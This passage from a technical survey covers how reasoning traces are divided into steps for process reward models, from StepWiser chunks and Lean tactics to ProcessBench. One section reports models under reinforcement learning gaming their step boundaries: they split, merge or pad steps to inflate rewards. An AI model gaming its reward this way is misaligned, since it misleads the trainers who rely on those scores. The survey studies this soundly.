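If 5% of all tokens came with a jump and 15% of high-entropy tokens did, the lift would be 3. They found that the lift rises steadily with the entropy cut-off and exceeds 1 for the most uncertain tokens, more clearly late in training than early. Uncertainty therefore predicts where the estimate changes better than chance does. The lift doesn't measure what share of the jumps happen at tokens the model was sure of, and a method that cuts only at uncertain tokens misses all of those jumps. The jumps are also changes in a network's estimate, and Guo and colleagues consider such estimates too inaccurate for language models. They measure the chance of success with rollouts instead.

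## StepWiser and other methods in which a model proposes the steps

A language model can read a solution and decide where each step begins, whereas methods that cut at uncertain tokens use only the model's probabilities, not the meaning of the text. In StepWiser, the model that writes the solutions also learns to mark their steps. Yang and colleagues had a second model re-divide long traces and trained a generator on the result. Other researchers prompt the model to write a heading or tag at each new step.

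### Chunks with a single purpose

*StepWiser* starts from a complaint about blank lines. Models tend to put one before and after a displayed equation, so splitting there separates "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" from the equation it introduces. Neither piece gives a judge much to evaluate. The StepWiser researchers, most of them at Meta, wrote three rules for a better piece, which they call a chunk:

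- A chunk has one purpose, such as setting up an equation, carrying out a self-contained calculation or stating a conclusion.
- Its lines form an unbroken flow, and a new chunk begins when the focus shifts.
- A new phase of the work, such as moving from solving to checking, also begins a new chunk.

These rules might divide the 20! solution into four chunks: the plan (lines 1 and 2), the factorisation of 200,000 (line 3), the factorisation of 20! (lines 4 to 13) and the final calculation (lines 14 to 16). The false equality in line 3 would then be in its own chunk. But the rules also allow a model to treat "factor both numbers into primes" as a single purpose and put lines 3 to 13 in one chunk, where the false equality would share a label with ten sound lines.

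To teach a model to divide its own reasoning, the researchers built training data as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, wrote 16 solutions to each of 20,000 mathematics problems.
2. They kept up to four right solutions per problem.
3. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, read the rules and divided each solution eight times, putting tags around the chunks.
4. They kept only the divisions that reproduced the original text exactly.
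5. They fine-tuned the small model on these, so that it now writes the tags as it solves a problem.

They did the same with a 7-billion-parameter model. Compared with splitting at blank lines, self-segmentation cut the average number of steps from 9.6 to 6.0 for the small model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the larger one. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose only from 44.2% to 44.7% for the small model and stayed at 73.3% for the larger one.

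The exact-match test catches cases where a model asked only to divide a text also edits it. Such edits are a serious risk for process supervision, because a segmenting model that corrected 2⁵·10⁴ in the 20! solution would remove the error that the labels are supposed to locate. StepWiser doesn't report how many divisions failed the test, which would have shown how often a 70-billion-parameter model alters what it copies. It also doesn't report how often the eight divisions of a solution agreed, though the data to measure this already existed.

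The fine-tuned model was trained only on correct solutions, so it may be worse at dividing incorrect ones into steps.

Step 3 required the large model to produce up to 640,000 rewritten solutions, and the paper doesn't report the compute for this separately. The rewriting is done only once, though, and having fewer steps reduces the number of rollouts. On the same kind of problems, StepWiser had 3.46 million steps to label, compared with 5.46 million for blank-line splitting. At the paper's 16 rollouts per step, that is about 32 million fewer rollouts. Even with the larger chunks, labelling solutions from the 7-billion-parameter model took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs.

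### How much the chunks contribute

StepWiser's verifier is a judge that writes an analysis of a chunk before giving a verdict. It is trained with reinforcement learning and gets a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the chunk's rollout label and 0 otherwise. The usual PRM is a classifier that outputs only a label, so the paper's main results mix the effects of the judge and the chunks.

An appendix separates them for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained both kinds of verifier on chunks and on blank-line pieces, and tested them on ProcessBench. The score, out of 100, combines success at finding the first error in faulty solutions with success at accepting error-free ones. They used Math-Shepherd's "any success" hard label and a second label that marks a step correct if the success rate after it is more than 0.8 times the rate before it.

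| Label and verifier | Blank lines | Self-segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Any success, classifier | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Any success, reasoning judge | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Ratio, classifier | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Ratio, reasoning judge | 31.0 | 36.2 |

Chunking made no difference to the classifiers' scores but raised the judges' scores by four or five points. With ratio labels and chunks, replacing the classifier with the judge added 12 points, so most of StepWiser's advantage comes from the judge. The researchers suggest that chunking removes noisy, uninformative steps and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to noise.

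That may be right, but two other explanations fit the table. First, chunks are larger than blank-line pieces, and larger steps tend to get less noisy rollout labels whether or not they are meaningful. Randomly merging neighbouring blank-line pieces until there were as few of them as chunks might have helped as much. Second, ProcessBench used a language model to re-divide its solutions, so a judge trained on chunks saw steps more like those in the test. The paper has no size-matched control, and it doesn't repeat the ablation for the larger model, where the judge scored 60.5.

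The chunks also serve as units for search. The model writes one chunk and the judge accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model tries again from the same point, up to five times. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on two mathematics test sets from 57.4% to 63.3%. StepWiser doesn't compare this with search over pieces split at blank lines, which would require more judgments.

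### Re-dividing long traces

Yang and colleagues wanted to label long, self-correcting solutions, but no open model both wrote such solutions and separated them into meaningful steps. They took about 2,000 published long traces, replaced every line break with a space, and had a language model divide the text again, using a procedure adapted from ProcessBench. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 on the result, which taught it the long style and the new divisions together.

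Their division balances "cognitive cohesion", which means merging steps that belong to the same idea, with "modular independence", which means that each step should be a distinct unit of reasoning. They also controlled the number and length of the steps.

The criteria can conflict, as the example in their appendix shows. A chord AB of a circle cuts off an arc of 120°, C is a point on that arc, and the task is to find the area of triangle ABC. The model writes that angle ACB is 60°, questions this with "Wait, no", then reasons back to 60° and confirms it again. The angle is actually 120°, because C lies on the shorter arc. Much later the model sets up coordinates and reaches the right area, 3√2/4. Cohesion would make the claim, the doubt and the confirmation one step with a false conclusion, but under independence the doubt could be a separate step, and a good one, since the angle was wrong.

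Steps made this way are long. The fine-tuned model wrote, on average, 6.9 steps of about 340 tokens each on GSM8K problems, and 25.8 steps of about 500 tokens each on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. By comparison, AdaptiveStep's pieces averaged 40 tokens.

A large step can contain several independent calculations. In another printed solution, the model has to rank five runners by speed. One step divides Evelyn's distance by her time correctly (4.5 / 1.25 = 3.6) but gets Briana's speed wrong (4 / 2.5 = 0.625 instead of 1.6), so the whole step is labelled 0. The next step calculates three more speeds, all roughly right, but is also labelled 0 because it ranks the runners using the wrong speed for Briana. These labels are defensible for training a PRM, but they locate the error in Briana's speed only to within a paragraph.

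Yang and colleagues do not describe any check that the re-dividing model kept the original words, or report how closely repeated divisions agree. Altered text does less harm in their method than it would in a benchmark, because they use the 2,000 traces only to teach a style. The PRM's labels apply to solutions that the fine-tuned model later writes and divides into steps itself.

They also never compared their divisions with blank-line divisions as training data for the PRM. They did test the trained PRM on solutions from a different reasoning model, divided by two simple rules. One rule cuts at words that signal reflection and merges short pieces, and the other cuts at blank lines. For each AIME problem, the PRM chose from ten solutions, at most two of them correct. It chose a correct one for 53.3% of problems with the first rule and 50.0% with the second, a difference of one problem out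 of 30. Switching rules also changed the results of the three other PRMs tested by at most one problem.

Yang and colleagues count this as evidence of robustness. But the result may barely depend on where the steps are divided, because their best-of-N procedure ranks a solution by the score of its last step, which ends where the solution ends under any rule. Earlier boundaries could affect that score only through the step markers that the PRM receives as input.

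### Headings and tags in the prompt

A prompt can ask a model to mark its own steps, with no need for a segmenting model or fine-tuning data. In *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tell the model to begin each step with a numbered heading. A parser finds the headings, and a solution without valid ones gets neither a process reward nor a format reward.

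Their process reward, marginal information gain (MIG), doesn't need a PRM. After each step k, the model being trained computes how probable it finds the reference answer. Let ℓₖ be the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the answer's tokens, and let ℓ₀ be its value before any reasoning. Then

reward for step k = max(0, ℓₖ − highest earlier ℓ).

Suppose ℓ goes −2.0, −1.5, −1.8, −1.5, −0.4. The first step earns 0.5. The second lowers the answer's probability and the third only restores it, so neither earns anything. The fourth earns 1.1. The total is 1.6, which is always the difference between the best value reached and the starting value. A model therefore can't earn anything by lowering ℓ and then raising it back to where it was.

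The extra computation lengthened training by 7.2%. MIG combined with rewards for the answer and the format beat GRPO with outcome rewards on all eight datasets. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the margin was 2.2 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on MATH. Each figure is from a single run. In a separate test on four text benchmarks, the average was 60.5% when the reward used only the answer's probability after the whole trace, and 63.0% when it used the probability after each step. Ordinary outcome rewards averaged 63.9%, so dividing the trace improved the process reward, but not enough for it to replace outcome rewards.

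Headings let a program find the steps, but they don't make the steps sensible. The paper's sample solution uses seven headings for three short calculations. One heading covers the statement that Rico has 14 + 10 dogs, and the next covers the result, 24. This is roughly the opposite of what StepWiser's rules produce. The format isn't fully reliable either. When Wang, Wang and colleagues sampled 100 GSM8K problems for a check, they had to drop 16 because the traces were malformed or had fewer than two steps.

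*Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides reasoning into episodes marked by numbered tags. Its method, GC²PO, slightly disturbs the model's internal representation at the end of each episode. An episode scores well if the model's predicted answers stay about the same and the representation keeps its strength. The idea is that sound reasoning should survive small changes better than a lucky guess. Over six mathematics benchmarks, GC²PO raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to 71.8%, compared with 69.6% for GRPO and 71.1% for the best competing method. It took 1.2 times as much computation as GRPO.

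The way GC²PO adds up its rewards gives the model a reason to write more episodes. Each episode receives an equal share of the outcome reward plus 0.8 times its own score, and the method spreads this over the episode's tokens. Averaged over a solution of T tokens, the reward is

(outcome reward + 0.8 × sum of the episode scores) / T,

leaving aside a rule that discards a few extreme token values. Suppose every episode scores 1. A right solution in five episodes gets (1 + 4)/T = 5/T, and a wrong solution of the same length in ten episodes gets 8/T. The example is stylised, and shorter episodes might score lower. But the outcome reward is divided by the number of episodes and the episode scores are not, so a model that learns to tag more often should be able to raise its reward without reasoning any better.

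### When the model games its own boundaries

Under reinforcement learning, a model can learn to divide its text in whatever way raises its reward, and several groups have observed this. The clearest measurement is in *ScalePRM* (2025), where one version of the reward gave 40% of its weight to the average step score and 60% to an overall verdict. Both the reward and the number of steps rose steadily during training. A problem that the model solved in 19 steps at training step 80 took 39 at training step 270, because the model had begun to split simple additions into several intermediate calculations.

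Splitting sound steps raises the average step score even when the number of mistakes stays the same. If two steps out of 19 are wrong, the average is 17/19, or 0.89. If the sound steps are split until there are 39 steps in total, the average rises to 37/39, or 0.95. A second version, which applied the step judgements more selectively and had no penalty for extra steps, inflated even more. Its PRM also became less accurate on the longer solutions and identified only a few of the wrong steps.

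A model can also learn to write fewer, longer steps if the reward favours it. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes models that came to write their whole solution as one step. This happened because the algorithm subtracted a baseline, the average reward of the other solutions in the group, at every step. In simplified form, a solution with total process reward 1 and a baseline of 0.2 per step has a net reward of 0.6 if it has two steps and 0 if it has five. Once the model had stopped dividing its text, the PRM was in effect an ORM. In the same experiments, summing step rewards also led the model to write more "thinking" steps and fewer steps that worked towards a solution, because the thinking steps scored higher.

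*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* reported this problem in 2024, before either paper. Models earned process reward by writing unnecessary steps or nonsensical text. The paper proposed clipping the rewards and changing them so that their total stays bounded as the model adds steps.

MIG rewards a step only when it reaches a new best value, which protects better against padding, though not completely. The total reward depends on the highest value measured, and each extra heading adds a measurement, so noise has another chance to produce a new high. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer traces keep some advantage for this reason. They also show a case where fine division hurt. Asked for tan A in a triangle, the MIG-trained model took 19 steps, broke a quadratic equation into tiny pieces and made a sign error, while the GRPO-trained model got the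 right answer in five. On a harder problem about divisors, the MIG-trained model got the right answer in 20 steps, while the GRPO-trained model got a wrong one in seven. Both cases are hand-picked, and the paper doesn't report how the average number of steps changed during training.

Neither StepWiser nor Yang and colleagues put their learned boundaries under this kind of pressure. StepWiser applies reinforcement learning only to the judge. It fine-tunes the solution-writing model on the solutions with the highest average chunk score, the quantity that models inflated in *ScalePRM*, but a single round of selection gives a model much less opportunity to exploit that score than hundreds of training steps do. Yang and colleagues use their PRM only to choose solutions and guide search. If either generator were trained on chunk scores, its three rules or two criteria would guard against inflated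 scores only as long as the generator kept following them as it had learned to in fine-tuning. A separate segmenting model, kept fixed, would be harder to game, but it would have to process every solution written during training.

Clear step boundaries may not be enough to make process rewards work, even when the model doesn't game them. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) divided reasoning at sentence ends, line breaks or explicit step tags, and scored the steps with a language-model judge, rules that matched intermediate values, or entropy. No combination gave a useful learning signal at any of three model sizes, on either the linear algebra or the logical inference dataset. The paper attributes the difficulty to scoring. Plausible step rewards, where they existed, were specific to the task, and those for linear algebra were quite different from those for logic.

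## Proof tactics, deductions and equations as steps

The grammar of a formal language fixes where each step ends, whereas headings, tags and learned chunks leave a model some freedom over this. A program checks whether each step is allowed. A widely used formal language is Lean, which is also a proof assistant, meaning software for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

### What a tactic does

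A Lean proof is usually a sequence of tactics, which are commands that change the proof's state. The state lists the goals still to prove and the facts available for proving them. A tactic may finish a goal, replace it with others or rewrite a fact. If a tactic fails, Lean reports an error at that point.

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) includes a proof with three tactics. A shirt costs $14.40 at 60% off, and a model has concluded that it originally cost $36. The proof uses s for the sale price and p for the original price, and it starts from two facts, labeled h₀ and h₁ in Lean.

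| Tactic | Effect | Fact h₀ | Fact h₁ | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | s = 14.40 | s = 0.4p | p = 36 |
| rw [h₀] at h₁ | Puts 14.40 in place of s in h₁ | s = 14.40 | 14.40 = 0.4p | p = 36 |
| ring_nf at h₁ | Rewrites h₁ in a standard form | s = 14.40 | 72/5 = p·(2/5) | p = 36 |
| linarith | Searches for a way to derive the goal from the facts | | | None left |

Every step here has an exact beginning and end, and Lean has checked each one. But an accepted tactic can still be useless, because Lean checks only that proving the new goals would be enough to prove the old one. For example, the tactic exfalso replaces the goal with "false", which must then be derived from the facts. Lean would accept it as the first step of this proof, since anything follows from a contradiction. But the two facts about the shirt don't contradict each other, so nobody could then finish the proof. Other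 accepted tactics are harmless but pointless, such as one that adds the fact that 2 + 2 = 4.

Tactics also vary greatly in how much reasoning they cover. The linarith tactic searches for proofs by linear arithmetic. Both starting facts are linear equations, so it should be able to finish this proof in one step instead of three, without the two rewriting tactics. The nlinarith tactic extends linarith by also multiplying facts together to prove nonlinear inequalities. If nlinarith fails, the error points to one word in the proof and doesn't show which part of the argument was missing.

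### Rewarding each tactic

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use Lean's error reports as rewards. Every tactic in a successful proof gets 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the first faulty tactic and all those after it get −0.1. They subtract the success rate of the sampled group of proofs from each reward and add the result to the ordinary GRPO signal, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token belongs to the tactic's name, which largely determines the strategy.

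Suppose one of four sampled proofs succeeds, so the success rate is 0.25. Each tactic in the successful proof gets 0.75, an accepted tactic in a failed proof gets −0.30, and a rejected one gets −0.35. The method therefore penalizes accepted tactics in failed proofs almost as much as rejected ones. This is cautious, since an accepted tactic may be useless, but it also means that sound steps in failed proofs score little better than errors.

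Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers and gave them 64 attempts at each problem in MiniF2F, which is mostly competition mathematics, and ProofNet, which is undergraduate mathematics.

| Prover and test | Before, % solved | GRPO, % solved | GRPO with tactic rewards, % solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
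| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

The gains over GRPO are at most 1.3 points, and an ablation suggests that locating the error contributed only part of them. Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, so the reward no longer depended on where the proof had gone wrong. STP-Lean trained this way still solved 58.7% of MiniF2F and 18.1% of ProofNet with 64 attempts. With 32 attempts, it beat the full method on MiniF2F, 57.7% to 57.1%. Differences of this size are close to the variation between runs.

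Rewards also depend on Lean's time limit for each proof. Training went worst with a limit of 5 seconds, because even fairly simple proofs ran out of time. A limit of 15 seconds gave the best balance. It sometimes beat 30 seconds, which Kim and Yun attribute to a bias towards short proofs. Tactic rewards may also teach a model to prove intermediate results first. In one of their examples, STP-Lean originally failed to prove x < 45/8 with a single nlinarith call, but after training it established intermediate results and then called nlinarith successfully.

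Rewarding usefulness directly is harder. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tried separate rewards for the number of tactics, how much automation each tactic used, and how much each tactic reduced the number of open goals. The tactic-count reward did slightly better than rewarding only success or failure, and the other two did slightly worse. The number of open goals is a crude measure of progress. By that measure, linarith gets all the credit in the shirt proof, and a tactic that splits a hard goal into two easy ones appears to make things worse.

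These rewards don't assess anything after the first error. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* labels later steps too, using Isabelle, another proof assistant. It checks each step in a separate run, replacing the proofs of all the other steps with "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept a claim without proof. However, Isabelle then also accepts false earlier steps as facts. If one of them equates two different numbers, an automated search that uses it can prove anything, so a later mistake may pass the check.

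### A conclusion and its premises

Reasoning in ordinary language has no tactics, but its conclusions rest on earlier statements. In 2023 Ling and colleagues introduced Natural Program, a format in which a model writes the premises of each step so that a verifier can check the step against them. Its weakness is that the model has to write in this format, which most reasoning traces don't use.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find the premises of each step after a solution has been written, whichever model wrote it. It defines a step's premises as a set P of earlier steps such that the step can be verified from P alone, but not if any member of P is removed. Linking each step to its premises turns the solution into a graph.

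The graph allows a third label besides "correct" and "wrong", the accumulation error, which is a step that follows validly from its premises when at least one of them is faulty. In the 20! solution, line 3 would be an ordinary error, and lines 15 and 16 would be accumulation errors because they reason correctly from the wrong factorisation in line 3. The factorisation of 20!, which comes between lines 3 and 15, doesn't depend on line 3, so it would still be labelled correct. Neither PRM800K's labels nor those of Uesato and colleagues make this distinction.

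To test the idea, Mukherjee and colleagues collected correct and incorrect solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into some of the correct ones. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with four premise labels and five error labels.

Larger models were good at identifying the premises. Llama 3.1 70B recovered about 97% of them, though 19% to 30% of the steps it named weren't premises. Extra premises do little harm, but a missing one can make a sound step impossible to verify.

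Seven models then classified each step, given either the whole preceding solution or premises they had identified themselves. According to the paper's summary, premises improved accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, but the full results range from a gain of 17 points for Qwen2.5-72B on GSM8K to a loss of 5 for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. With premises, the small Llama model marked too many correct steps as wrong, and its accuracy on steps in correct MATH solutions fell from 91% to 51%.

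The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, by the kind of step.

| What the model sees | Correct steps, % | Errors, % | Accumulation errors, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole preceding solution | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Its own list of premises | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |

Accumulation errors show by far the largest gain, but part of it comes from how the test works. When the model is given the whole solution, it chooses among all the labels in a single prompt. In the premise method, it checks for mathematical and logical errors in separate prompts, and a program then follows the graph to mark accumulation errors. Running the same separate checks on the whole solution would show how much the shorter context contributes. The improvement on ordinary errors, from 60.9% to 75.3%, is better evidence that premises help, although it is confounded by the same difference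 in prompts.

Checking steps against their premises has since spread to research-level work. In *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, a separate language model reviews important steps, seeing only the steps that each one cites. A second review covers the whole solution, partly to check for missing steps. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) adds the surrounding context to the premises, because a proof may state once that a and b are real numbers and rely on that for pages.

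### Equations a program can check

An equation is a smaller unit than a deduction, and symbolic mathematics software can often check it without a model. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, check equations this way while a model is still writing. Their program finds each completed equation in the text and divides a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c. It then evaluates both sides of each equation with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. If the equation contains variables, the program substitutes sample values and compares the results. A check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

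In the third line of the 20! solution, the program would reject 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ and accept the equality that follows it. It would then discard anything the model wrote after the mistake, add a sentence giving the values of the two sides, and let the model continue.

Elimelech and colleagues tested this on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics. The program intervened in 53% of the answers of Qwen3-30B, the strongest of the three models, and raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%. A 4-billion-parameter model improved only from 23.4% to 24.8%. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on answers in which the program found a false equation and hardly changed on the rest. The models wrote only 6% to 7% more text. The method corrects a model as it writes and doesn't train it, though its low overhead would make it attractive as a source of rewards.

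The program can't detect that a true equation is irrelevant or that the model misread the problem. It also works only for equations that hold for all values of their variables, and many equations in school mathematics are instead conditions to solve for a variable. It skips an equation if one side is a single symbol or if the two sides contain different variables, which excludes x² + 2x + 1 = 0. But 5x = 6x − 14, a correct PRM800K line from the fraction problem, has x on both sides and is true only at x = 14. The program would probably report it as an error unless a filter for very short claims removed it. The check suits symbolic mathematics, with its long chains of identities, much better than word problems.

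### Actions in a planning problem

Generating the reasoning from a formal problem also gives exact labels. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which a problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and treat each action as a step. A planning program computes the shortest solution from any state, so it can determine both whether an action is allowed and whether it helps. Lean can't determine whether a tactic helps.

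Each action gets one of five rewards. The table illustrates them with a Tower of Hanoi puzzle in which two discs must move from peg A to peg C. Every move in that puzzle can be undone, so the example of a dead end comes from Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes.

| Kind of action | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | Moving the large disc while the small one is on top of it | 0 |
| Dead end | Pushing a Sokoban box into a corner away from its target | 0.25 |
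| Backtracking | Moving the small disc to B and then straight back to A | 0.5 |
| Allowed but not optimal | Moving the small disc to C first | 0.75 |
| Optimal | Moving the small disc to B first | 1 |

At each state, the program tries several random actions, scores them and translates them into sentences with templates. It then takes the optimal action and repeats until it reaches the goal. This produced 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems in 11 domains without graphics processors. The labels are exact, but their five possible values are a convention, and Pisano and Navigli chose to score a dead end higher than a forbidden move.

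They trained PRMs on PRM800K or Math-Shepherd data, with and without the planning steps, and further trained a strong existing PRM on the planning steps. The reported 13.4% average improvement on ProcessBench is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from the Math-Shepherd model, whose score rose from 30.4 to 44.0. Two PRMs trained on PRM800K gained about 2.4 points each, and the existing PRM gained 0.1. The PRM800K models improved on grade-school and MATH problems but not reliably on olympiad-level ones.

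The gains were larger outside mathematics. On MR-Ben, a benchmark that includes biology, medicine and logic, the two PRM800K models gained about 6 and 9 points. Pisano and Navigli suggest that planning data teaches a PRM to check whether the conditions for a step are met, which would explain the larger gains, but they tested this only by reading 100 examples. They didn't train their main models on planning data alone because its template sentences are much stiffer than real reasoning.

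### Translating ordinary steps into Lean

Unlike planning problems, most reasoning doesn't start out in a formal language, so it must be translated before a proof assistant can check it. In *Safe*, Liu and colleagues translate it one step at a time. A language model divides a solution into steps, using PRM800K solutions as examples, and GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem for each step that needs checking. A prover then tries up to 16 times to prove each theorem. Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved.

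The paper applied this method to Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 MATH problems, which contained 43,652 steps. Lean accepted the translations of 30,809 steps as well-formed statements, which is 70.6%, although the paper prints 72.2%. Of these statements, GPT-4o-mini judged that 80.9% matched the original step, and the prover proved 81.2%. This means 57% of all steps had a well-formed translation that GPT-4o-mini judged faithful. The paper doesn't report how many of those translations the prover also proved, but the totals imply between 44% and 57% of all steps. Some of the other steps, such as restatements of the problem, needed no check.

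A failed proof is only weak evidence that a step is wrong. Of the steps that the prover proved, 56.7% came from solutions with right answers, compared with 40.4% of those it couldn't prove. Liu and colleagues therefore train a small network to score a solution from its sequence of states. Given five of Llama 3.1's solutions to each MATH test problem, this network picked a right one for 55.1% of problems and Math-Shepherd's PRM for 58.1%. Using a weighted product of their scores gave 60.0%. But combining Math-Shepherd's PRM with an ordinary ORM gave 59.6%, so the formal proofs added little for this model, though they added 2.3 points for a weaker one.

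The judge's 80.9% may hide the errors that matter most. For verification, a faithful translation of a wrong step must also be wrong. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making valid steps invalid and checking whether their translations could still be proved. If they could, the translator had silently corrected the mistake. In one altered example, x satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Kimina, a model fine-tuned for translation into Lean, declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the premises contradict each other and the false conclusion follows from them.

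All four fine-tuned translators that Cornish and colleagues tested made many silent corrections, and those that translated valid steps best made the most. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, made significantly fewer. The test misses some failures, because a translation can be false for reasons unrelated to the original mistake. It also uses artificial errors, which Mukherjee and colleagues found easier for models to detect than real ones, so the results may not carry over to models' own mistakes.

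Several groups have responded by defining more carefully what a translation must preserve. *FaithSieve* (2026) rejects a Lean statement that proves the converse or assumes what it should prove, even if it otherwise matches. *ProofFlow* (2025) translates a proof into lemmas that list their dependencies, because many informal steps have no direct equivalent among Lean's tactics. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), on proofs from Euclid, also divides the informal proof into pieces before translating it. *StepProof* (2025) checks proofs sentence by sentence, and small manual edits to the original text raised its success rate. Such edits are useful to someone writing a proof, but a verifier that needs them is no longer checking exactly what the model wrote.

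### Reasoning with no formal counterpart

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) shows why translating even finished proofs into Lean is hard. The system checks undergraduates' work by dividing it into "smallest progression units", each a minimal self-contained statement. It then separates declarations, such as "let n be even", which always pass, from assertions, such as "so n² is even", which Lean must verify. One student step may contain several assertions, and Lean needs more detailed steps than people normally write, so the system has to fill gaps without repairing the student's argument.

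The 57% from *Safe* is the best available estimate of how much ordinary mathematical reasoning these methods cover, but it is probably too high. The solutions were fairly short, the subject suits Lean, and a language model judged the translations. Geometry and combinatorics are harder to express in Lean, and traces with hesitation and backtracking have more sentences that, like the plan in the 20! solution, contain no claim a proof assistant could check.

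Misreadings are even harder to catch because they enter as premises. The model's sentence about the shirt gives only the original price, $36. GPT-4o supplied both facts in the Lean theorem, including the one that turns "60% off" into 0.4p. If a solution had used 60% of the price instead and the translator had kept that premise, Lean would have accepted a valid deduction from the wrong equation. The translator could expose the error by substituting the correct premise, but it would have to solve that part of the problem itself.

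## ProcessBench and DeltaBench, and how splitting affects finding the first error

When no program can check the reasoning, testing whether a verifier finds mistakes requires solutions whose mistakes people have already marked. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark that many later papers on PRMs use to measure how well a model locates the first error.

### Building ProcessBench

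Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team had twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families solve problems from GSM8K, MATH, and two olympiad-level datasets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. They kept 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 for each of the other datasets. A verifier reads a problem and the numbered steps of a solution, and returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds none.

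In one printed example, the problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The error is in the third of the solution's five steps, which uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) with θ = 208°. The right-hand side is missing a minus sign, so the solution ends with 28 instead of 152.

Some of the models that wrote ProcessBench's solutions put a blank line after every equation, and others used hardly any. Zheng and colleagues thought this would make it hard to hold annotators to one standard, so they replaced every line break with a space and had Qwen2.5-72B put blank lines back in to separate the paragraphs. In their example, a solution about the foci of an ellipse went from eleven paragraphs to four. Several of the original eleven only introduced or displayed an equation. One of the four new paragraphs gives the formula for the distance from the centre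 to a focus and calculates that distance.

The model that re-divided the solutions into steps changed the content of fewer than 0.5% of them, and Zheng and colleagues removed those whose final answer changed. Any other edits do little harm, because the annotators marked errors in the edited text.

Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution, with a reference solution to consult. Three people judged each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then, if needed, a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed, which removed about 30% of solutions.

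| Subset | Faulty / error-free solutions | Average steps in faulty solutions | First three annotators agreed, faulty / error-free, % | Right answers with faulty reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 / 193 | 5.3 | 66.7 / 95.9 | 3.5 |
| MATH | 594 / 406 | 6.8 | 59.4 / 91.9 | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 661 / 339 | 8.9 | 52.8 / 85.0 | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 759 / 241 | 8.6 | 47.8 / 80.1 | 51.8 |

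The agreement figures cover only the solutions that ProcessBench kept. The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of those, or roughly 46% of all the solutions they judged. The discarded solutions probably include many in which the error had no obvious position, such as a mistake that begins in one step and takes effect in the next. ProcessBench therefore probably understates how often the location of an error is debatable.

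### One score from two accuracies

ProcessBench reports an F1 score, which combines two accuracies. Let E be the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier names exactly the right step, and C the share of error-free solutions that it accepts. Then

F1 = 2·E·C / (E + C).

Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K. On the GSM8K subset it scored E = 53.1% and C = 95.3%, so its F1 is 2 × 53.1 × 95.3 / 148.4 = 68.2. The ordinary average is 74.2.

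F1 stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, so it penalises verifiers that approve nearly everything. When Zheng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B to act as a judge, it accepted every error-free GSM8K solution but found only 15.5% of the errors, giving an F1 of 26.8. A verifier that accepted every solution would score 0. A verifier that names step 4 when the error is in step 3 gets no more credit than one that notices no error.

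### Why the task stops at the first error

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error to keep their experiment clean and their labelling costs manageable. Zheng and colleagues add another reason to stop there, which is that it can be unclear whether the steps after an error should count as correct. For example, if a step finds x = 2 when x is really 3, the later steps may use valid algebra but start from the wrong value.

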